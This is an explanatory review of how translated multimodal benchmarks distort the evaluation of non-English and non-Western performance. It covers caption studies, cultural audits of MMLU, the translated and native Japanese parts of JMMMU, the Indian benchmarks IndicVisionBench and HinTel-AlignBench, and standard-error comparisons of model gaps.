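The gap between machine-translated and native captions was 5.0 points. Professional translation closed 3.4 points of it, which suggests that about two thirds of the gap came from poor translation. Buettner and Kovashka attribute the remaining 1.6 points to differences between English and German speakers in what they notice and how specifically they name it. For example, English captions mentioned trousers more than twice as often as German ones, while German captions mentioned tables more often.

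Even the 1.6 points may not be purely cultural. The native training captions came from the same group of crowd workers as the test captions, so a model trained on them also learns how those workers write. Frank and colleagues report that native German captions in Multi30K average 9.6 words, while professional translations average 11.1.

Buettner and Kovashka tried three ways to close the gap, all of which changed the English captions before machine translation. Replacing object names with more general words, such as "animal" for "dog", gained 0.3 points. Having the language model LLaMA-3 paraphrase the captions freely gained 0.7, and so did giving it examples of how German writers name things. Combining both kinds of paraphrase gained 1.3, which still left the model 3.7 points behind the one with native captions. LLaMA-3 tended to oversimplify, for example by reducing a description of a flamboyant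 young woman in a red bikini and a feathered headdress to "bikini-clad woman".

Buettner and Kovashka warn that they tested only one language and one translation model, and later work shows that the warning was justified. In *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity* (2025), Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka raised the limit on translation length from 40 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which they say significantly improved translation quality. They also changed some training settings. Machine translations then scored 37.4 in German and native captions 38.8. The gap had shrunk from 5.0 points to 1.4, so much of the original difference did not come from how Germans see pictures.

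In Japanese the gap was much larger, 38.5 against 44.7. Cultural distance could explain this, but the translation system may also be worse at Japanese. Buettner and colleagues had no professional translations, so they could not separate the two explanations.

They also tried a new remedy, in which a model that could see the picture rewrote each English caption, guided by a native speaker's description of a similar picture, before the translation system translated it. Adding these captions to the training data raised the German score to 38.8, the same as with native captions, and the Japanese score to 41.2, less than half of the way to the score with native captions. Training with the rewritten captions used twice as much text, so the German result does not prove that they are as good as native ones.

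A larger Japanese experiment had similar results. *WAON* (2025) compares three sets of ten million captions, two from Japanese web pages and one translated from English, all passed through the same filter. Models trained on either native set did clearly better on two tests of Japanese culture. The native sets also mentioned the things in the tests 5 to 12 times as often. But the sets contain different pictures, and those in the translated set are mostly Western, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures.

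### Native captions of Western pictures

Most of the other comparisons use the same pictures for native and translated captions, which makes them fair but prevents them from detecting bias in the choice of pictures. All but one of the non-English collections that Berger and colleagues used reuse pictures from English datasets. A Japanese writer captioning a photograph of a baseball game in Ohio can leave out the name of the sport, but has no opportunity to describe a Japanese festival.

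The choice of pictures affects descriptions in every language. For each of its languages, Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures from places where that language is spoken, and Berger and Ponti counted how many things people mentioned when describing them. Writers in all 31 languages mentioned more things in the pictures from Japanese-speaking places than in those from English-speaking places. Whether a picture came from the writers' own region made little difference in most languages, although Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai writers mentioned more in pictures from their own regions. With only 100 pictures per language, a single event can strongly affect the results, and 17 of the Ukrainian pictures show the same protest.

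Test makers still translate captions of COCO pictures despite knowing about these problems. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) introduces a test in 14 languages, with machine-translated captions corrected by native speakers. The paper acknowledges that people who correct a translation tend to keep its sentence structure, and that it did not check how natural the corrected captions sound. It also warns that, because the pictures mostly show North America, a model with a high score may still handle a language poorly in its own cultural setting.

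## Measuring how far a translated benchmark distorts results

Most people who use a benchmark see its scores, and perhaps a ranking of models, but never read its captions or questions. Before relying on a translated benchmark, they need to know how many of its questions depend on knowledge of the source culture, and whether models would rank differently on questions from the place where the models will be used. Researchers have studied the first issue most thoroughly on text-only tests. JMMMU, a Japanese test that includes both translated and newly written questions, is the closest study of the second that uses images.

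### Auditing the questions

MMLU is an English multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It has no pictures, but developers translate it for the same reasons that they translate picture tests. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, checked how much of it relies on knowledge of a particular place, and released a version in 42 languages called Global-MMLU. Their procedure would work for most benchmarks:

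1. Draw a sample from every subject. The team took 50 questions from each, or 2,850 in all.
2. Have several people judge each question in the original language. The 200 annotators included paid professionals and community contributors. At least three of them judged every question and more than three judged 96.4%, which makes over 11,000 judgments.
3. Ask what a person must know to answer correctly. The annotators looked for three kinds of knowledge: cultural (a group's customs, beliefs or art), geographical (a region's landmarks or natural features) and dialect (the slang or idioms of one community). If they found cultural or geographical knowledge, they picked the culture or region from a list.
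4. Count the votes. A tag stands if at least half of a question's annotators applied it. A question with any tag is culture-specific, or "culturally sensitive" in the team's wording, and the rest are culture-agnostic.
5. Copy the tags to the translated versions and report the scores on the two groups separately.

The annotators tagged 792 of the 2,850 questions, or 28%, as culture-specific. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were for Western culture, 4% for South Asian and 1.1% for African. Of the region tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. About three quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

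The share was 68% in the humanities and about 2% in science, technology and mathematics. A translator could therefore keep nearly all of MMLU's science questions but would have to replace most of the history and philosophy questions.

The team took 50 questions from each subject regardless of its size, so the 28% is an average over subjects and the share in the full test may differ. The voting rule is also generous, since a question counts as culture-specific even if half of its annotators disagree. Annotators disagreed most about Moral Scenarios, whose instructions mention moral standards in the US, yet every sampled question in that subject received a tag.

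The tags also describe the English question, so they are the same for every translation. A question about the French Revolution would have the same tag in the French and Korean versions, although French pupils learn the answer at school.

Annotators in this kind of audit should see each picture with its question. "What is this vehicle?" looks culture-agnostic on its own, but answering it takes cultural knowledge if the picture shows a Dutch street organ.

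### Whether the ranking of models changes

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 language models in each language, first on the whole sample and then separately on the culture-agnostic and culture-specific questions. On the culture-agnostic questions, the rankings averaged 3.4 changes, totaling 3.7 positions. On the culture-specific questions, they averaged 5.7 changes, totaling 7.3 positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that progress on translated MMLU is not enough to show progress in other languages.

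Part of this difference comes from the sizes of the two groups. Culture-agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them has to resemble the overall ranking. The culture-specific group has only 792 questions, so chance affects its ranking more. A fairer baseline would be the ranking on 792 questions drawn at random from the whole sample. The team also made a smaller version, Global-MMLU Lite, with 200 questions of each kind per language, and reports that rankings still changed more on the culture-specific ones, particularly in languages with little training data.

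Culture-specific questions were not consistently harder for models. On the main sample, the large open models averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the others. Singh and colleagues explain that most culture-specific questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well, while the culture-agnostic group contains many science and medicine questions. On the Lite version, scores were lower on the culture-specific questions.

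The method of translation can also distort scores. In Yoruba, which has little training data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated culture-specific questions than on human-translated ones. In French, models generally did better on the human translations. The team suggests that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. If so, such a test overstates how well they understand Yoruba as people write it.

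### Using a language model as the auditor

Thousands of human judgments are expensive, so some teams use a model instead. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate 12 English text-only tests into 60 other languages, and then to flag culturally unsuitable items. The prompt asked whether an item's cultural background would definitely change its meaning or correct answer in the target language, and instructed GPT-4o to answer no if unsure.

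This is a much narrower question than the one Singh and colleagues asked. A benchmark question about the US Constitution requires American knowledge, but its correct answer is the same in Thai. The difference shows in both teams' results on MMLU. GPT-4o flagged about 2% of the items, counting each language version separately, while people tagged 28% in Global-MMLU.

Even so, GPT-4o flagged more than human experts did when they judged the same items by the same question. The experts checked between 1,619 and 2,452 items in each of 16 languages, and these included the items that GPT-4o had flagged in nine of the tests. Results for five of the languages:

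| Language | Items GPT-4o flagged | Share of these that experts also flagged | Share of the other items that experts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 706 | 54.0% | 16.0% |
| Dutch | 653 | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Japanese | 848 | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| German | 980 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Vietnamese | 450 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to flag religious topics and obscure regional references even when the answer would stay the same. They removed all the flagged items anyway, reasoning that such items assume a Western point of view. That choice is defensible, but its criterion differs from the one in the prompt.

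The experts' objections to unflagged items, shown in the last column of the table, may be the more serious problem. GPT-4o flagged only about 1% of the collection. If Japanese experts would object to 4.6% of the rest, the items GPT-4o missed would far outnumber those it caught. The 4.6% figure may not hold across the collection, because the team chose the unflagged items for review partly by their translation scores. In Dutch, GPT-4o's flags were uninformative, since the experts objected to flagged and unflagged items equally often.

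The experts may not have applied the same standard either, since a range from 1.3% in Vietnamese to 54% in Chinese is hard to explain by cultural distance alone. An auditor could reasonably use a model to choose which items people review first, but people should also check a random sample of the items the model passes.

### JMMMU: translated and Japanese questions side by side

An audit shows what a test contains, but to find out whether this affects scores, researchers have to give the same models both translated and local questions. *JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024) did this with images. It started from the 900 validation questions, in 30 subjects, of MMMU, a widely used English test of university-level questions about diagrams, tables, artworks and other images.

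The team dropped six subjects that it judged particularly unfamiliar to Japanese people (art, art theory, geography, history, literature and sociology). The 720 questions for translation came from the other 24, such as biology, electronics and accounting.

GPT-4o drafted the Japanese text, and nineteen university students, including members of the team, corrected it for fluency and for the usual technical terms. All were native speakers of Japanese with knowledge of the relevant fields. They also changed dollars to yen at a rate of 1 to 100, which gives prices a realistic number of digits and keeps the sums simple. Where a picture contained English text, they overwrote it in an image editor. In one accounting question, they replaced a table of unit costs with a Japanese version in yen.

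To replace the dropped subjects, the students wrote 600 new questions, 150 in each of four subjects. These were Japanese Art (such as ukiyo-e prints and Noh theatre), Japanese Heritage (temples, shrines and other sites), Japanese History, and World History based on what Japanese textbooks teach. Most of the pictures came from Wikimedia Commons. The students kept the wording simple and tried to make sure that no answer option stood out, so that a model could not easily guess the answer without using the picture.

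The team tested 19 models. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Translatable questions, in English | The same questions, in Japanese | New Japanese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 51.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.1 | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.1 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.3 | 34.7 | 42.5 |
| Mantis 8B | 36.0 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| EvoVLM JP v2 (made for Japanese) | 33.9 | 32.2 | 45.2 |
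| GPT-4o without the pictures | 44.9 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| Random guessing | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.0 |

The first two columns contain parallel questions, so the difference between them measures the effect of language. On average, the models lost 4.3 points when the questions were in Japanese. The two models made for Japanese lost at most 1.7 points.

The row for GPT-4o without the pictures shows that it scored 40.3% on the translated questions. Adding the pictures raised that score by only 11.5 points, but raised its score on the new questions by 31.2 points. The new questions are therefore the better test of whether a model can use what it sees, regardless of their Japanese content.

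Onohara and colleagues also tested the common practice of translating a benchmark's questions but leaving the text in its pictures in English. They ran each model on three versions of 360 questions whose pictures contained text: all in English, with only the question in Japanese, and with both in Japanese. The effect varied by model. InternVL2-8B scored 43.9%, 38.3% and 37.2% on the three versions, while CogVLM2-19B scored 32.8%, 31.9% and 34.4%. With only 360 questions, differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

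In that experiment, GPT-4o's score oddly rose from 48.1% to 55.3% when only the question was in Japanese. The team traced part of the increase to the prompt's instruction to give the answer directly, which GPT-4o followed more often in English. In Japanese it tended to reason step by step first, which led to more correct answers.

The same thing happened in a one-by-one comparison of a larger set of 600 questions. GPT-4o's overall scores in the two languages were almost identical, but it got 28.6% of these questions right in only one language. In about 70% of the cases where only the Japanese answer was right, it had written out its reasoning only in Japanese. Its score of 51.8% on the translated questions therefore probably overstates how well it does under the stated rules.

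### Which gaps are larger than chance

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differ by 1.2 points on the translated questions and by 15.7 points on the new ones. To know whether either gap means anything, a reader needs the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the test makers had happened to choose other questions of the same kind. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is

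SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For Claude on the 720 translated questions, this is √(0.506 × 0.494/720), or 1.86 percentage points. GPT-4o's standard error is also 1.86. The standard error of the gap between two scores is

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which here gives 2.6 points. On the 600 new questions, the standard errors are 2.04 for Claude and 1.92 for GPT-4o, and that of the gap is 2.8.

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
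|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated (720) | 50.6 | 51.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| New Japanese (600) | 51.0 | 66.7 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

A gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance, by the usual rule of thumb. The gap is half a standard error on the translated questions and more than five standard errors on the Japanese questions.

The formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, which usually makes the true standard error smaller, so the 1.2-point gap might still be real. The gap is about 9 questions, 373 correct answers against 364. Only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong contribute to it. If there are *D* of these, the standard error of the difference in correct answers is about √*D*. For 9 questions to be two standard errors, *D* could be no more than 20, so the models would have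 had to be both right or both wrong on at least 700 of the 720 questions. GPT-4o's own results in two languages matched much less often than that.

Showing that the two parts of the test give different results requires comparing their gaps directly, because a clear gap on one part and an unclear gap on the other could still be compatible. The gaps differ by 14.5 points, with a standard error of 3.8. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

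In the table of scores, Claude beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by 6.4 points (2.4 standard errors) on the translated questions but lost to it by 9.3 points (3.3 standard errors) on the Japanese ones. Someone choosing between the two models for use in Japan would have picked a different one depending on which part of the test they looked at.

### Why the Japanese gap does not have one clear cause

Onohara and colleagues conclude that a model's skill in Japanese and its knowledge of Japanese culture are separate, and that a test consisting only of translated questions could lead developers to overestimate a model. The scores support the first claim better than the second. Sixteen of the 19 models tested on JMMMU, including all three commercial ones, scored higher on the local Japanese questions than on the translated ones, so the results do not show that local questions are harder. If anything, the translated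 part underestimated GPT-4o's performance on Japanese material.

The opposite wouldn't follow either, because the two parts differ in much more than culture. One is largely science, engineering, medicine and business, and the other is largely art and history. Identifying a temple takes knowledge, while solving a circuit problem takes several steps of reasoning. The commercial models may differ in how much they know about art and history from any culture. Claude and GPT-4o scored only 0.8 points apart on the full English MMMU, but Western art and history are a small part of it. A direct test would compare the two models on only the art and history questions in English.

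The size of the gap also depends on the subject. GPT-4o led Claude by 24.0 points in Japanese Heritage, 21.4 in Japanese Art and 13.4 in World History, but by only 4.0 in Japanese History. With 150 questions per subject, each gap has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the models may be equally good at Japanese history.

Some of GPT-4o's mistakes on the new questions had little to do with knowledge. The team attributed 53.8% of the mistakes to missing knowledge, as when the model recognised Shuri Castle but did not know the facts the question required. Another 30.8% came from misreading the picture. For example, it mistook Sado Island for Ishigaki Island and then correctly named the animal Ishigaki is famous for. In 10.6% of the cases it refused to answer, usually because the question required it to identify a person, such as the bacteriologist Hideyo Noguchi. The team analysed only GPT-4o's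 mistakes, and a model that refuses more often would score lower without knowing any less.

JMMMU's translated part is also a best case for translation, because the team first removed the subjects most foreign to Japanese readers. Translating all 900 questions would have kept the Western art and history, but JMMMU has no scores for that version. Its results therefore show what a carefully chosen translated test leaves out, and show less about the effect of leaving cultural bias in.

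Another limitation is that the JMMMU team classified whole subjects rather than individual questions. Singh and colleagues found culture-specific questions in subjects that sound neutral, including 18% of the business questions in MMLU. Some of JMMMU's 150 translated business questions may likewise depend on American practice, even though their prices are in yen.

### Newer scores

The pattern persisted through a year of rapid progress. *JMMMU-Pro* (Baek, Aizawa and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of December 2025 on a corrected version of JMMMU. The corrected version turns the 50 open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones and repairs two faulty items. It also counts unreadable answers as wrong, whereas the original program replaced them with a random guess. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2024.

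| Model | Translated questions | Japanese questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4 | 55.8 |
| Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B (made for Japanese) | 42.6 | 59.2 |
| Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B (made for Japanese) | 36.7 | 61.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are 1.8 points apart on the translated questions, or about one standard error. On the 600 Japanese questions they are 9.5 points apart, or 5.6 standard errors; GPT-5.2 got 87 wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 30. With error counts this low, the Japanese questions are nearly too easy to compare the best models, because a handful of faulty questions could account for a good share of the remaining errors.

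The small open models show a reversal like the one in 2024. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general multilingual model, beat Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B by almost 14 points on the translated questions and lost by 5.7 on the Japanese ones. The second gap is less certain than the first because it is only two standard errors. Models made for Japanese don't always do better on the Japanese questions, as two larger and older Sarashina models scored below Qwen on both parts.

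JMMMU-Pro is a harder version of JMMMU with the same 1,320 questions. Each question and its picture form a single image, such as a photographed exam sheet or whiteboard, so the model has to read the Japanese text as well as understand the picture. An image generator made about 95% of these images, and the team made the other 67 by hand because the generator could not produce them properly. People checked the generated images and rejected 29% in the first round. Most open models did much worse in this format. Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B, for example, fell from 59.2% to 26.7% on the Japanese questions, close to guessing. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 95.0% and GPT-5.2 rose slightly, to 88.3%. Baek and colleagues found that models that read Japanese text more accurately also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.59.

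### Western bias in the models themselves

A translated test does most damage when models are better at Western pictures than at others, because it then samples only the material on which they do best. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, measured this with a simple ratio:

bias = (score on the Western part of a task) / (score on the East Asian part)

A model that is equally accurate on the Western and East Asian parts has a bias of 1, while one that gets 60% on the Western part and 40% on the East Asian part has a bias of 1.5.

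They tested six models on three kinds of task. In the first, the models named household objects in photographs from different countries. In the second, they answered questions about pictures, mostly COCO photographs for the West and pictures chosen by local people for East Asia. In the third, they guessed which emotion a work of art evoked, and the team compared their guesses with the answers of English and Chinese speakers who had seen the same works.

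More than 90% of the models had a Western bias on each task. Asking in Chinese reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

To find out where the bias comes from, the team built two models that were identical except for the language model inside. One used Llama 2, trained mostly on English text, and the other used Baichuan 2, trained on a balanced mixture of English and Chinese. Both language models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. On picture questions asked in Chinese, the Llama version had a bias of 1.50 and the Baichuan version 1.17. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the Baichuan version's bias from 1.45 to 1.17 but barely changed the Llama version's.

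Adding Chinese captions later, when the team connected the language model to pictures, did not consistently change results on the factual tasks. Ananthram and colleagues conclude that developers have to deal with the bias early, when they choose a language model's training text. This fits the results on JMMMU, where models made for Japanese did better on the Japanese questions than other models with similar scores on the translated ones. The developers of the Japanese models had used text originally written in Japanese as well as translations.

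The ratio has the same weakness as a comparison of JMMMU's two parts. The Western and East Asian questions came mostly from different datasets, and if the East Asian ones were harder, a model with no bias would have a ratio above 1. The comparison between the Llama and Baichuan versions is more reliable because both answered the same questions. The team also treats the country of a photograph or the language of an annotator as a stand-in for culture, which it acknowledges is a simplification. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the size of the bias in current models may be quite different.

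### When training raises one score and lowers the other

If translated and local tests measured the same thing, training that improved a model on one would improve it on the other. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent check, although it is mainly about a new training method. It tests versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on xMMMU, a set of 300 MMMU questions machine-translated into six languages, and on CVQA, which uses locally chosen pictures.

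As a baseline, they trained each model in the standard way on 135,000 examples taken from collections built on COCO and GQA pictures and machine-translated into nine languages. The smaller model's average xMMMU score rose from 32.2% to 33.4%, while its average CVQA score across all 39 language-country pairs fell from 41.6% to 40.0%. The larger model's xMMMU score stayed at 33.2%, and its average CVQA score on the six pairs that the team highlights fell from 48.5% to 45.9%.

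The gain on xMMMU is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that translated training data helps on translated tests. The fall on CVQA is more consistent, since it appears at both sizes. Du and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can make a model fit its training languages too closely and lose ability in others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CVQA scores also fell in several of the training languages, including Spanish and Chinese. Training on more COCO pictures may also prepare a model poorly for pictures from Ethiopia or Japan, but the team did not test this.

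On a third test, MaXM, the same training raised the smaller model's average from 24.7% to 30.7%. The answer format may matter here, since models must write their MaXM answers in the language of the question, which training in Hindi or Thai teaches them to do. In CVQA they only choose from a list.

The new method, which trains the model's early layers to represent the content of pictures, did better than standard training on all three tests. But for the smaller model, it gained 3.4 points over the untrained version on xMMMU, the translated test, and only 0.4 on CVQA. Reporting only the translated test would have greatly overstated the improvement that Amharic or Indonesian users could expect with pictures from their own countries.

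### What a misleading score means for users

The most direct consequence is a bad choice of model. Suppose that in 2024 a museum in Kyoto wanted a model to answer visitors' questions about its collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would have looked equally suitable on the translated part of JMMMU. But in Japanese Art, GPT-4o answered 60.7% of the questions correctly and Claude 39.3%. A small company looking for an open model to run on its own computers could reject Sarashina for its poor translated score, although the model did well on Japanese material.

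Onohara and colleagues cite an experiment in which models wrote recipes from photographs of food. Some commercial models did worse than smaller open models trained on Japanese recipes, which suggests that the commercial models lacked enough knowledge of Japanese food. Someone asking how to cook a dinner they had photographed would notice this immediately, but a translated test of mathematics and electronics would not reveal it.

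Scores also influence what developers work on. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who tune their models to translated MMLU risk fitting them to its cultural biases, making knowledge of the United States part of the standard for every language. The Du experiment gives a small example of how this could happen. Standard training raised the smaller model's xMMMU score but made it worse on local pictures, so a developer who tested only on xMMMU would have kept the trained model.

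These studies measured answers to test questions, and none followed people using the models. It is still unknown how often a wrong answer about a dish or a temple causes real trouble, and how often users notice and correct it.

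## Keeping translation but changing the pictures

A translated benchmark keeps photographs from somewhere else. One fix, used by several multilingual tests, is to replace the photographs but still translate some of the text. These tests differ in how much of the text passes through English and at what stage, so their questions can be very different even when their pictures are equally local.

### Local pictures and native captions

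Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues made the captions that Ye and colleagues, and Berger and Ponti, later compared, and described the process in *Crossmodal-3600* (2022). They chose 30 of the 36 languages roughly by their share of web content, and added English and five languages with little web content: Bengali, Cusco Quechua, Maori, Swahili and Telugu.

The photographs come from Open Images, a large public collection, and only those with GPS coordinates in their files were used. A program looked for 100 photographs per language, taken where people speak it. It started with the languages that had the fewest candidates, such as Persian, so that other languages would not take those photographs first. When it could not find enough, it widened the search to a country where people speak the language, then to the continent, then to the whole world. Only two languages needed photographs from beyond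 those countries. Persian needed 14 from elsewhere on the continent, and all 100 for Hindi could come from anywhere in the world, because the program had already given the suitable Indian photographs to Bengali and Telugu.

Coordinates show where someone took a photograph, but not who took it. Thapliyal and colleagues noticed that several photographers had names that were unusual for the place, and suspected that some were tourists.

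The captions had to follow one style in all languages without being translations. The annotators, most of them native speakers, could all read English, and they worked in two rounds:

1. They saw 15 pictures with English captions from a captioning model and rated each caption. This taught them the style without long instructions.
2. They saw the same pictures one at a time, without the English, and wrote a caption in their own language. The team chose batches of 15 so that people would forget the exact English wording.

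The instructions asked writers to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend. Writers had to identify the main object, its relation to other things, the activity, the most noticeable attributes and the setting, and then combine these in one caption. They also had to name things as specifically as was practical, preferring "young boy" to "young child" and "young child" to "person".

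The result is 261,375 captions, usually two per picture in each language. For a photograph of racing cars in the Porsche Museum in Stuttgart, a Spanish writer mentioned the number 42 on one car and a Thai writer called the cars convertibles. Neither detail is in the English captions, so translating them could not have supplied either one. But English still influenced the captions' style, because the model that set it had learned it from English captions.

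Thapliyal and colleagues then checked whether these captions were useful for ranking captioning models. People compared the output of four models on 600 of the pictures, and the team calculated how closely an automatic score agreed with these comparisons. The correlation was 0.88 when the score used the Crossmodal-3600 captions, and 0.68 when it used COCO pictures with machine-translated captions.

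Crossmodal-3600's advantage over COCO probably came from using the same pictures that people had judged, rather than from its native captions. When the team machine-translated the dataset's own English captions into the other languages, the scores agreed with people's judgments about as well as before. Translations from five other languages, including Greek and Swahili, did equally well or slightly better. The team suspects that clumsy wording mattered little because its raters cared more about information than fluency, and the automatic score is not very sensitive to fluency either.

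### From a caption to a question and back

Captions alone don't make a question-answering test. *MaXM* describes a way to turn the Crossmodal-3600 captions into questions in English, French, Hindi, Hebrew, Romanian, Thai and Chinese. One Romanian question in the finished test asks what kind of flowers bloom on the side of the road. Suppose the caption behind it was the Romanian for "Lupins in bloom at the roadside". (The caption is invented here, but the question and its answers are real.) The pipeline would handle it as follows:

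1. A translation system puts the Romanian caption into English.
2. A program picks out words that could serve as answers, such as "lupins", and a language model writes an English question for each one. A model then answers the question from the caption alone, and the program drops the question if the two answers disagree.
3. The translation system puts the question and answer into Romanian.
4. The program checks that the answer appears in the original caption, and drops the pair if it does not.

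The automatic checks discard most of the material. For Thai, 7,200 captions yielded 415,180 English question-answer pairs, of which 286,024 passed the check in step 2 and 95,531 remained after translation. The checks also remove sound questions. In Romanian, step 4 removed 68% of the questions with the answer "white" because the translation system had used the masculine form where the caption had the feminine.

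Captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture, so this method produces few questions with the answer "no". The team therefore trained another model to write questions directly in each language for the answers "yes", "no" and "none".

Native speakers then kept the correct questions, rewrote the awkwardly worded ones and discarded the rest. In a sample, the share needing no change ranged from 47.4% in Thai to 66.5% in Hindi, and the share rejected ranged from 15.9% in Hebrew to 31.6% in Romanian. Reviewers also rejected 19.9% of the English questions, which had never been translated, so many of the faults must come from the question generator. Translation affected the wording more. Reviewers wanted to reword 27.9% of the Thai questions and 25.1% of the Chinese ones, against 17.5% in English. One Thai question ended with a polite particle that implied the speaker was a woman.

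Finally, at least two other people per language added more correct answers. Accepted answers to the question about the flowers include "lupine", "purple flowers" and "long purple flowers", so a model can answer correctly without knowing the plant's name. A Thai question about the location of some boats has ten accepted answers. The finished test has 2,142 questions, about 300 per language.

### Which biases MaXM removes

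MaXM avoids several problems of a fully translated test. Its pictures are not from COCO, its captions record what native speakers noticed, and its answers are in the language of the question.

The paper lists among its limitations that the captions may contain mistakes and biases, which the models then amplify. The question generator and the translation system can add false statements or unnatural phrasing, though the team thinks automatic checks and human reviewers greatly reduced this. The paper also lists a shortage of answers such as "no", which the extra question generator only partly corrects.

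Another limitation is that reviewers had to reject questions that need "too specialized knowledge". The example is about the speed of a type of plane, but the rule could also exclude a question about a local ceremony. In every language, about 40% of the questions begin with "is", "how many" or "what color" in their English version. Some of these depend on the place, such as a Hebrew question about whether a building has signs in Arabic, but most probably test recognition of what is in a local scene rather than knowledge of local life. The Hindi pictures may not even show local scenes, because Crossmodal-3600 did not choose them by region.

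MaXM also gives up parallel questions, since each language has its own set. It tested BLIP-2 by translating every question into English and the model's answers back. The model scored 63.3% on the Hindi questions and 48.7% on the English ones. This gap can't come from a better understanding of Hindi, because BLIP-2 read every question in English, so the Hindi questions or their answer keys must have been easier for it.

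### Indian pictures with English questions

Two Indian benchmarks from November 2025 restore the parallel questions. The first, *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025), starts with English questions before moving to the Indian languages. It has 4,117 pictures for question answering, covering 13 topics such as food, religion and architecture. Volunteers took 615 of them on their own devices, and cultural experts found the other 3,502 through Google Search, aiming for about 100 per Indian state or territory.

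People wrote keywords for each picture, and a model expanded them into a detailed English caption. Gemini models then wrote six English questions with answers, which human reviewers corrected. One of the six always contained a false assumption that the model being tested had to reject. For about 1,000 pictures, Gemini also translated the questions into the main language of the region, and people corrected the translations. A separate set of 106 pictures has questions in English and all ten Indian languages. Including its text recognition and translation tasks, the benchmark has about 5,000 images and more than 37,000 question-answer pairs.

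On the parallel set, GPT-4o marked the short answers from 0 to 10. Some of the average scores on one of the two short questions were:

| Model | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.22 | 8.33 | 7.96 | 7.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.98 | 6.87 | 6.92 | 5.94 |
| GPT-4o | 7.59 | 7.08 | 5.54 | 4.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without the pictures | 4.14 | 4.76 | 4.24 | 4.80 |

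GPT-4o lost 2.7 points between English and Odia, while Gemini lost half a point. In the text-only check in the last row, Gemini earned half or more of its score without the pictures, but it needed them to do well. With only 106 pictures, small differences in the table mean little.

Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on all six types of English question, but it had also helped to write the questions. Human correction reduces any advantage this gave it, but probably does not remove it. Every model scored poorly on questions with false assumptions. In English, Gemini averaged 5.79 on these and GPT-4o 2.95. Faraz and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking about a state in its own language, and models generally did best in English.

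### Translated and Indian items in one test

*HinTel-AlignBench* (Chigrupaatii, Kanishka and colleagues, 2025) combines translated and Indian items, as JMMMU does for Japanese, but includes an English version of every item. It has 3,902 Hindi questions and 4,110 Telugu ones.

Three of its parts are translations of English tests: VQAv2 (a later version of VQA), RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) and CLEVR-Math (sums about coloured shapes). Commercial systems translated them, and one reviewer checked each item. Reviewers accepted 79% of the VQAv2 items unchanged. The other two parts are Indian. One takes questions with diagrams from the Joint Entrance Examination, a national exam for engineering courses that appears in several languages. The other uses pictures from the Hindi- and Telugu-speaking regions covered by VAANI, an Indian collection with native captions. GPT-4.1 wrote multiple-choice questions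 from the captions without seeing the pictures. The team removed questions that the model could answer from the text alone, and then people removed other poor ones.

These are the average scores of nine models on the Hindi version, in percent:

| Part | Questions | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (translated) | 1,000 | 53.7 | 66.3 |
| RealWorldQA (translated) | 765 | 54.0 | 62.5 |
| CLEVR-Math (translated) | 1,000 | 43.0 | 58.6 |
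| Entrance exam | 192 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| VAANI | 945 | 85.9 | 83.8 |

Chigrupaatii and colleagues report an average loss of 8.3 points in Hindi and 5.5 in Telugu, although the averages they give for the Hindi comparison (58.5 in English and 51.2 in Hindi) differ by 7.3 points. They tested fewer models in Telugu, so the two losses are not directly comparable. On the parts that both languages share, three models averaged 68.6 in English, 62.5 in Telugu and 61.5 in Hindi.

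On VAANI the loss disappeared, and the models did slightly better in Hindi than in English. This does not show that they understood Indian pictures well. The team found that some of the English versions were defective, either because they had lost part of the meaning or because they gave the options in English when the picture contained Indian text. GPT-4.1 also wrote weak wrong options, so the models may have guessed many answers.

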